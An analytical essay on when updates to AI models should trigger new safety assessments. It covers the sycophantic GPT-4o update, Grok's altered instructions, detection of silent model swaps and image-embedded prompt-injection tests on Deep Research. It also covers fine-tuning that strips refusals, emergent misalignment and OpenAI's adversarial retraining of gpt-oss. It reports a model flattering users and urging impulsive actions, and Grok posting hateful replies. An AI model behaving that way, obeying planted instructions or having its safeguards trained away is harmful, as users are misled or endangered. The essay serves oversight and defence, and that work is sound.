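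The main frameworks and laws differ on the baseline:

| Rules | Baseline for a later version |
|---|---|
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | The last version that had a full assessment |
| Anthropic's policy, since May 2026 | Every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No earlier model, but existing reports must still cover the risks |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The model as of the last update to its Model Report |
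| EU code | The justification in the current Model Report |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None, though large developers must publish their own test |

A written report is a reasonable baseline because it stays the same when the weights change. Larch's March report would still record a score of 40 after the fifth update. But OpenAI's clause on incremental updates, which covers "unexpectedly significant" gains, does not specify a baseline for measuring them. A team could compare each update with the previous month's version and find no significant gain five times in a row. The state laws have a similar gap, since a developer could treat its latest release as the "existing" model it modified. Adding "since the last assessed version" to either rule would close the gap.

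### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a well-chosen capability baseline would not have caught the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model sycophantic. OpenAI began putting the new version into ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

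OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how a company checks an update.

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by internal experts | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |

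OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide. It checked for severe risks such as bioweapons only in potentially frontier models.

The update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI tested the combined model as well as the individual changes, but this helped little because it had no test for sycophancy.

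OpenAI then released the update because its test results were good, despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

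By that point, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year, all under the same name. It later published more about some incremental versions. For GPT-5.1, it issued an addendum to the GPT-5 system card with new safety results. By then, its standard tests covered signs of psychosis or mania in users and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably did not require a new capability assessment for the April update to GPT-4o. A change of personality seemed unlikely to push the model over a capability threshold, and the framework does not track sycophancy. The EU code, published that July, is broader because it covers material changes in how a model tends to behave, which can undermine the case for accepting its risks.

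The Sunday night repair to the system prompt was also an update. If a rule had required a full assessment before any such change, the sycophantic version would have run for longer. It seems sensible to let a company restore an assessed version immediately and make urgent repairs before testing them.

### GPT-4.1 without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers the same month and published no system card. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, the company distinguished between frontier and fine-tuned models and pointed to its 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

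Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller reason when GPT-4.1 later reached ChatGPT's paying subscribers. McKay quotes him as saying that the model added no new modalities or ways of interacting, did not surpass o3 in intelligence, and matched GPT-4o on standard safety evaluations. OpenAI launched a public page of safety results at the same time.

This is a decent argument against repeating the expensive capability tests, because OpenAI had assessed o3. It would have been better at launch, when o3 was not yet on sale and nobody outside OpenAI could check the comparison. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the model added very little risk but objected that OpenAI had not published even one sentence saying that it had run its tests. He also pointed out that a faster and cheaper model can make some harmful uses practical for the first time, and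 that outsiders did not know whether OpenAI had carried over its earlier safeguards.

SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI, built a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security instructions written for GPT-4o and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. The chatbot was three times as likely to go off topic and allow misuse when using GPT-4.1 as when using GPT-4o. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the old instructions did not solve the problem. Rewriting the instructions from scratch gave better results but took four to five hours.

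Heidecke and SplxAI could both be right. OpenAI measured how the model behaved in its standard tests, while SplxAI measured how well a customer's existing instructions worked after a switch to the new model. Many customers would probably have changed the model name in their software and kept the old prompt. A developer could cover this case with little effort by testing each new version with a sample of prompts written for the version it replaces.

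### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, went wrong at least three times in 2025 because of changed instructions rather than new weights. In February it briefly censored some sources after what xAI called an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In May it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial…* (2025). The change bypassed the company's review process. Engadget reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

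Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its instructions had changed twice shortly before. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI rewrote Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Then, late on 7 July, a software update restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

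xAI's explanation blamed the old instructions. Its engineers removed or varied parts of the text to find the lines responsible, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces three of them. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which in a hateful thread led it to repeat the hate. Another told it not to fear offending people who are "politically correct", which is close to the line that xAI had added in public that weekend. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell how much each change contributed.

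The promise to publish prompts was useful, but publication reveals only the text that a company chooses to publish. Readers could see the weekend's edit, but not necessarily instructions added through another part of the software.

No test of scientific knowledge would have detected any of these problems, because Grok could answer science questions as well as before. A short automated test of its replies to hostile posts, run whenever the full set of instructions changed, might have caught the July problem before it went live.

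### How outsiders detect a silent change

Anyone can compare a model's answers before and after a suspected update. But a single different answer proves little, because models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers. For Larch it would work like this:

1. Send the same prompts many times in March and again in August.
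2. Line up pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they match.
3. Compare the matches within each month with the matches between months.
4. Shuffle the March and August labels many times, and see how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

Suppose two March answers match at 20 positions out of 50 on average, two August answers also match at 20, and a March answer matches an August one at 16. The distance between the months is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16, or 8. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, the tester concludes that the model has changed. This threshold gives the test a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real change.

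With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change when the researchers had quantized a model or watermarked it (given it a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written). The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) with the Llama weights that Meta had released, and found that 11 served something different. Each test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so chance cannot explain that many differences.

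This method needs too many requests for constant monitoring of many models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which uses the probabilities some APIs return for the most likely next words. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and looked for lasting shifts in those probabilities, at an estimated cost of 14 cents a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices. In trials on models they had altered themselves, an altered model showed stronger signs of change than an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time.

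The same researchers watched 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate would imply about six. This is fairly good evidence that the OpenAI versions they watched, including the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06, were more stable than most. However, they suspected a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. Without confirmation from the providers, they could not calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms. Lambda and Nebius declined to discuss earlier suspected changes, though Nebius said it regularly makes changes.

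Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next words. A tiny change in the weights can make a model that used to alternate between the two words consistently produce one. For $2.20 a year, this method ranked an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a version of Gao and colleagues' test at the same cost. The researchers then monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one, the Mistral redirect. Two others, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had also redirected that month, so those providers may have made a similar swap.

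A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest providers also use different settings for randomness and repetition and may add their own system prompts, all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that first adjusts for such differences across a batch of answers, then counts the answers that still look unlikely for the advertised model. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, 10% of which went to another model, the test's power (its chance of detecting the switch) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', had no power in the main comparisons once the researchers had set them to tolerate honest differences.

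The three weak results all involved the previous release of the same model, which is the case closest to an ordinary update. In one, the test's power was zero, and it rose to only 7% when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as GPT-4o.

### From a detected change to a judgment about danger

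A large statistical change need not make a model more dangerous. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two models' answers and the difference in their accuracy on coding problems. One of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study was probably a superficial change in how the provider turned the model's output into text. The most sensitive methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so they will flag many updates that don't affect safety.

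A dangerous change can also go undetected. If Larch's company weakened a filter that acts only on questions about viruses, the weights would stay the same, and so would the answers to "x" or to a Wikipedia prompt. A test of this kind could have shown that the April version of GPT-4o differed from the old one, but not that it was sycophantic, because a harmless change of tone could produce the same result.

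To find out whether Larch has become better at virology, someone has to rerun the virology questions, preferably on a version that rarely refuses. Outsiders seldom have such a version, but an alarm can show them when Larch's answers changed. If the answers changed on 10 August and the latest assessment in Larch's Model Report is from March, the EU's AI Office can ask the company what testing it did before the update and which version it used as the baseline.

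## Adding voice, images and video

When Larch's company adds a camera or a voice, users can put new kinds of material into the model or get new kinds out. A new input lets the model see or hear, while a new output lets it speak, draw or make video. A model with both can also edit, which means that a user uploads a photograph and gets back an altered one. OpenAI deals with the resulting risks in several different places:

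| Addition | How it could cause harm | Where OpenAI mainly deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | A novice photographs a failed experiment and asks what went wrong | Preparedness Framework, under biology |
| Image input | Someone hides instructions in a picture that an agent will read | Safety tests of the product |
| Image output | The model draws a usable diagram of a dangerous procedure | Preparedness Framework, under biology |
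| Voice output | The model talks many people into a false belief | Preparedness Framework until April 2025, then mainly usage policies |
| Voice or video output | The model imitates a real person | Usage policies |
| Image editing | The model undresses someone in a photograph | Usage policies |

The division depends mostly on how large the harm is. A faked nude photograph can do lasting harm to the person in it, but that harm is far below the scale of death or damage that OpenAI's two safety frameworks address. A company could therefore launch an image editor that hurts thousands of people, one at a time, without its severe-risk framework requiring a new assessment.

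Laboratory photographs are a harder case, because a test in text may already cover them. The 100 questions used to test Larch describe each failed experiment as an expert would. A novice might not notice that a culture has gone cloudy, or know that it matters. Suppose Larch solves 40 of the problems from an expert's description, 22 from a novice's, and 36 from a novice's photograph. Using photographs gives the novice 14 more right answers, although the company's score is still 40. If the company set its threshold of 50 for expert descriptions, the March result probably covers photographs too. The result would not cover them if they show details that even experts leave out, so the company should still rerun the questions with pictures. OpenAI's virology troubleshooting questions already combine text and images.

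### Instructions hidden in images

OpenAI tested whether Deep Research would follow planted instructions, using five text attacks and a multimodal version of the same five. The multimodal attacks succeeded more often than the text ones. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages and sample sizes.

| What the planted instruction asked for | Text, before protections | Images, before protections | Text, after | Images, after |
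|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer such as "hacked" | 8 of 198 (4.0%) | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | 0 of 197 | 0 of 39 |
| An answer such as "access granted" | 6 of 192 (3.1%) | 3 of 28 (10.7%) | 0 of 196 | 0 of 32 |
| A random location | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 5 of 27 (18.5%) | 1 of 197 (0.5%) | 1 of 38 (2.6%) |
| A plug for a website | 6 of 197 (3.0%) | 2 of 37 (5.4%) | 0 of 197 | 0 of 35 |
| An irrelevant translation | 3 of 199 (1.5%) | 5 of 37 (13.5%) | 0 of 198 | 0 of 37 |
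| All five | 30 of 986 (3.0%) | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

The individual image figures are very rough. Five successes in 27 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 38%. But the gap between the two totals is much too large for chance to explain, and a company that tested only text before letting its agent read images would have underestimated the risk almost fourfold.

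The protections clearly worked on these attacks, but the evidence is weaker for images. One successful attack in 181 image trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is as high as the rate for text before OpenAI added any protections. OpenAI would have needed about 600 image trials with no successful attacks to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.5%. The attacks tested were also mild, and OpenAI expected some real ones to be more advanced.

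### Vision for GPT-4, voice for GPT-4o

OpenAI has treated new modalities as additions to an assessed model since before it had a safety framework. Its 2023 system card for GPT-4 with vision focused on image inputs and built on its earlier work for GPT-4. In 2024 it did much the same with GPT-4o, a single model that accepts text, audio, images and video.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* states that the voice modality "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". GPT-4o scored Low in three of the four categories in the then-current framework and borderline Medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI put its extra effort into problems that speech creates, such as identifying a stranger from their voice or generating someone's voice without permission. It asked outside testers to concentrate on speech input and output, and said this built on the earlier GPT-4 work.

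Dividing the effort this way was sensible because a voice was unlikely to change the biology score much. Persuasion was a harder decision because it was the category closest to the next level, and a warm, fluent voice seems most likely to matter there.

In a separate model card for GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that image capabilities were "explicitly out of scope" for the assessment, a limit that became important later. The same document mentions tests of how the model handles images, so the exclusion presumably refers to generating images.

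### From a footnote to biology tests

In March 2025 OpenAI enabled GPT-4o's image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) addresses severe risks in a footnote, which says the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations beyond those originally conducted for GPT-4o".

This is weak support if the original assessment left out image-making. OpenAI could have made a better argument by pointing out that it had rated GPT-4o Low for biological and chemical weapons, and that a model cannot draw a procedure it has not learned. However, a clear diagram might help a novice more than a paragraph with the same content, and OpenAI itself warned that without safety controls the model could provide "schematics and instructions for making weapons". A small test of such diagrams would have settled the matter.

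The addendum is much more thorough about other harms. OpenAI placed protections before, during and after generation, and with all of them in place, 97.1% of prompts taken from outside testers' attacks gave a safe result. OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photographs of children. But the launch loosened one safeguard as it added a capability, because OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures, which its older image generators had tried to block.

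A year later OpenAI ran a test of this kind on ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. It used prompts designed to produce, for example, an infographic that could help a novice make a biological toxin, and a bioweapons expert examined the images. The expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI therefore applied the protections it uses for a High model in biology, including a new policy for images. It tested the filter that enforces this policy with 772 images and found it about as accurate as its text filters.

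The newer model had more knowledge and could draw dense text, which may be why its images were more useful. An expert test of the 2025 model might also have found a few worrying diagrams, but OpenAI published no such test, so there is no way to tell.

OpenAI did not test Images 2.0 for cyberattacks or AI self-improvement because it reasoned that image models are "unable to create and execute code" in a way that would matter. But an image can contain code for a person to copy out, and by September OpenAI had partly changed its approach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-improvement but describes tests for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the image models the questions it normally puts to language models and had them write their reasoning and final answer inside a picture. A grader then marked the answer.

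Neither of the two image models in the product reached High in either field. OpenAI kept the High-level biology protections anyway, as a precaution.

The September method lets evaluators compare an image model with a text model on the same questions, but it measures what the model knows, not whether its diagrams would help anyone. The April method did measure whether the diagrams would help, though only through one kind of expert judgment, and the September card does not mention repeating it. The two tests would work best together. If Larch's image generator scored 30 on the virology questions but drew excellent protocols when a user supplied the facts, only the April method would reveal the problem.

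Test results for safeguards may not carry over even between two modes of one product. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, which can search the web and reason before it generates an image. On a set of hostile prompts, OpenAI's filters caught 96.1% of the policy-breaking images from the standard mode but only 87.5% of those from thinking mode. Thinking mode produced far fewer such images (6.7% against 22%), so about 99% of results were safe in both modes after filtering.

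Under Google's framework, an image or audio model that Google builds on Gemini could count as a later version of an assessed Gemini model. If so, it would not automatically get a full assessment. Google's check on later versions includes input and output types, so it should pick up a new image generator. The check's general benchmarks are less useful, because a model can score lower than its predecessor on text and still draw better diagrams than any earlier version.

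### Sora and the missing category

OpenAI's explanations for not testing its video models for severe risks got shorter over time. The *Sora System Card* (2024) went through all four risk categories in OpenAI's framework at the time. It set aside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, reasoning that these risks come from models that deal with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, all "currently beyond Sora's scope as a video-generation tool". It accepted that Sora could pose a persuasion risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering, and described OpenAI's protections against deceptive video as the response.

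Four months later OpenAI removed persuasion, the only category it had thought relevant to video, from the framework. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published that September, does not mention the framework, although the new model produced more realistic video with synchronised sound.

OpenAI still tested Sora 2 against its usage policies. It generated videos with a version of the model that rarely refuses and measured how much of the unsafe material its filters blocked. They blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used a person's likeness, 95.5% of prohibited political persuasion and 95.1% of violence and gore. At launch OpenAI also blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in. This restriction probably did more to prevent impersonation than the filters, which checked sound through a transcript that doesn't record whose voice is speaking.

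Leaving biology out of the Sora 2 card was probably reasonable at the time, since a video model that gets small physical details wrong would be a poor way to learn laboratory work. That omission is harder to justify after the findings on Images 2.0. Video could show how to handle equipment, which is hard to learn from text, so a later video model would need at least a brief expert check. OpenAI withdrew Sora as a consumer product on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), so that product will not get such a check.

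The first Sora system card reports that outside testers had shown users could turn harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger filters for editing, and it also limited uploads of people's faces. By the end of 2024, at least one large developer had publicly identified editing as a separate danger, a finding that deserved more attention elsewhere.

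### Grok's image editing

A year later, users of X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people with a short typed request. Many used it to undress the people in them, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that users made and spread on the platform in late 2025 and early 2026. According to internal documents she also cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

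Probably none of the severe-risk frameworks would have required a new assessment for this, but EU law had a rule that fits the case much better. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms, including X, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must cover the service's "related systems", including algorithms, and the ways people use the service.

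On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including illegal content and gender-based violence. It is also investigating whether X carried out a special risk assessment of those functions before deploying them and sent the Commission the report.

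The facts on that second question look bad for X. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X had been deploying Grok in various forms since 2024, including to generate images. Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

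Vergnolle finds that Grok comes in three variants and argues that X should have assessed it because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. She rejects the possible argument that Grok is a separate service. Her view seems right at least for the version that answers inside X's posts, since it shares the platform's users and publishes to the same feed.

The investigation was still open in early December. Opening it does not prejudge the result, as The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* pointed out, and the Commission can impose interim measures, accept commitments from X or find that X broke the law. The Commission seems to take the quality of these assessments seriously. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the Commission's fine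 against the shopping platform Temu, which had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining the risks of its own service.

### A trigger tied to a function

The Digital Services Act asks what a platform is about to let people do, whereas most of the rules in developers' frameworks ask how capable a model has become. The two kinds of trigger catch different changes:

| Change | Trigger tied to the model's capability | Trigger tied to a platform's functions |
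|---|---|---|
| A large platform adds an edit button that uses an existing image model | Probably not | Yes, if the effect on risk is likely to be critical |
| The developer puts a stronger model behind the same button | Yes, if the gain is large enough | Unclear, though the annual assessment should cover it |
| The developer loosens the filter on the button | No | Unclear, for the same reason |
| A small app adds the same button | Probably not | No |

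Tying the trigger to functions is practical because a new function, such as photo editing, is easy to notice without measuring any gain in the model's ability. The duty also falls on the company that runs the platform, which knows who its users are and how quickly a picture can spread. The same image model might do far more damage in a public feed than in a private design tool.

A regulator can also more easily establish that a required assessment never took place. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains that platforms must send each report to the Commission and their national regulator as soon as they finish it, even though the public may see it only much later. If X sent no report on Grok before launch, the Commission can find that out without reconstructing any tests. A regulator can't check so easily when a developer privately decides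 that an update is too small to test.

The wording "likely to have a critical impact" has the same weakness as OpenAI's "plausible chance", because someone has to judge the impact before doing the assessment that would measure it. X could say it did not expect people to use Grok this way. That would be a poor excuse for image editing, given what OpenAI had published about Sora, but it might be a fair one for a function nobody had tried before.

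The function rule is weakest in the second and third rows of the table. Suppose X had launched Grok's editor with a filter that blocked nudity, assessed the editor properly, and removed the filter six months later. Although the button would look the same, a regulator could argue that undressing people was a new function, and X could reply that it had only changed a setting. The EU's code for AI models would handle this better for a model it covers, because it can require an update when a filter is weakened.

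An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. It applies whether or not a tool's launch had a critical impact, so a company can no longer defend the tool by disputing that impact. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are the best answer when regulators could enforce the existing ones more vigorously. But the ban also covers small apps, which the platform rule leaves out. For voice cloning and deceptive video, which the ban doesn't address, a company must still decide for itself before launch whether the new function requires an assessment.

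## Customer fine-tuning and released weights

Customer fine-tuning leaves Larch's own weights unchanged, but the March assessment was based on the assumption that only the company could train the model. Fine-tuning can give customers' versions more virology knowledge or make them refuse fewer requests. The company's options for dealing with such versions depend on whether customers train Larch on the company's servers or download the weights.

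| | Fine-tuning service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company can screen it | The company never sees it |
| Finished model | The company can test it before anyone uses it | The company may not know it exists |
| Use | The company can monitor it and close accounts | Nobody can monitor all of it |
| An error in the assessment | The company can withdraw the model | Copies stay in circulation |

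*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Later fixes reach only the people who install them. A release can also weaken the safeguards on models the company still hosts, because attackers may be able to use open weights to find flaws in similar closed models (Bengio et al.).

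### What further training can do

Customers can add skills to a model by fine-tuning it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service for the reasoning model o4-mini in which the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. In principle, this works for any skill the customer can grade, including laboratory troubleshooting.

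Customers can also remove a model's refusals, sometimes very cheaply. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) mentions an attack that cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. Customers can weaken a model's safety by accident too. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which dates from when OpenAI's customers were fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, found that common, harmless training data could have this effect, though less than harmful data did. The models of that time are long out of date, but the finding still matters for data screening, because an insurer's training data could contain nothing harmful for a screener to find and still weaken the model's safety.

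In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, made models behave badly on unrelated questions. A company that tested a customer's model only in the customer's own field could miss this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven across test questions. None of the training schedules they tried clearly reduced the damage while teaching the narrow task equally well. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well it would behave when answering that question afterwards. If this result holds up, a company could use it to choose test questions for customers' models.

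### Catching bad fine-tuning jobs

Researchers have proposed defenses for several stages of the fine-tuning process. *Antibody* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of harmful examples without making the model worse at the customer's legitimate task, while *Safety at One Shot* tries to repair the model after fine-tuning. *Surgery* (2026) assumes that the company cannot separate harmful examples in a customer's data from harmless ones, which is sensible because an attacker can choose examples that look innocent.

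*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a different approach, in which an AI agent examines the training data and the model before and after training, then scores the risk of each job. In more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, the best version of the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless jobs. It still struggled with harmless training that had subtly damaged a model's safety.

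Suppose Larch's customers submit 10,000 jobs and ten of them are attacks. At those rates, the agent would flag about six of the attacks and 100 legitimate jobs. Staff could review those 106 jobs by hand, so the agent would be useful. But about four attacks would get through, so the company could not assume in its assessment that nobody can train away Larch's refusals.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

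Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to estimate how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI attempted this before releasing two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model as released was below High in all three fields that the company tracks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether it would remain below High after an attacker retrained it.

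OpenAI researchers considered an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology data with a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises. They did not test AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the High capability threshold and that a little more training would not change this.

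| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Errors in 108 published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |
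| Professional hacking exercises | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints |

The released model scored about 0% on the first of these tests because it refused to answer. The extra training made little difference on the hacking tests. The original model never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible against a copy of some software but would probably attract attention on a live system.

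The study also raised doubts about restricting training data, one of the few protections that might survive retraining. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several sets of biology-related data. Yet after both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way.

### Why OpenAI released it

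OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after adversarial training. The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. Wallace and colleagues found that o3 outscored the retrained gpt-oss on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and gpt-oss led on that test by one point.

OpenAI also compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, whose weights anyone could already download. On tests by SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss averaged roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to it. OpenAI had not retrained the other models, so gpt-oss probably added less than the comparison suggests.

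OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's 2025 model cannot lower the rating. The comparison with rivals measures only how much risk this release might add. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the danger of relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could bring open models to High even if each one added little.

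Scoring below o3 was also only modest reassurance, because nineteen days earlier OpenAI had been unable to rule out High for ChatGPT agent, which mostly matched o3. In OpenAI's favor, the adversarial training used Deep Research data to cover searching, the agent's main advantage, and the resulting model still did not overtake o3. The release seems defensible to me on this evidence, but by a smaller margin than "did not reach High" suggests.

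### What the outside reviewers disputed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on faulty protocols, for example, and a new test built from protocols that are not online.

METR (2025) submitted 17 of the recommendations and later published its own account. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. The missing criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. Its rating therefore depended heavily on the fourth, the test on published protocols, and outsiders could not see why failing that test should keep a model below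 High. One recommendation was to drop the test from the thresholds because it is an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. The new test somewhat strengthens OpenAI's position, since o3 fell short of the expert threshold there too.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases its own weights for others to develop further. The omission is serious because an attacker who starts from the start-up's version needs much less money and skill.

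Even so, OpenAI did more than some of its competitors. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that before releasing a model, Meta and DeepSeek do not visibly ask what malicious fine-tuning could do.

### A wider margin for released weights

Tse and colleagues, at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend that developers of open models set more conservative triggers for capability tests. The Larch example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose Larch scores 47 after testers fine-tune it, three points below the threshold, and that outsiders' techniques then triple its effective compute each year. If each doubling adds 4 points, Larch would gain about 6 points a year and pass 50 within six months.

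If the company hosts Larch, it can retest the model in the autumn and add safeguards, but it can do neither for copies of released weights that users have already downloaded. For Larch to stay below 50 for two years, its score after fine-tuning would have to be 37 or less on the day of release.

Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which limits the danger mainly to well-resourced attackers. This protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper and others publish smaller or already modified versions.

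### Opening a service for a model already on sale

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, opening a model to customer fine-tuning can call for new tests if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI tells customers that it runs safety checks on every fine-tuned model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harmful content, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If a model gives too many bad answers in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment.

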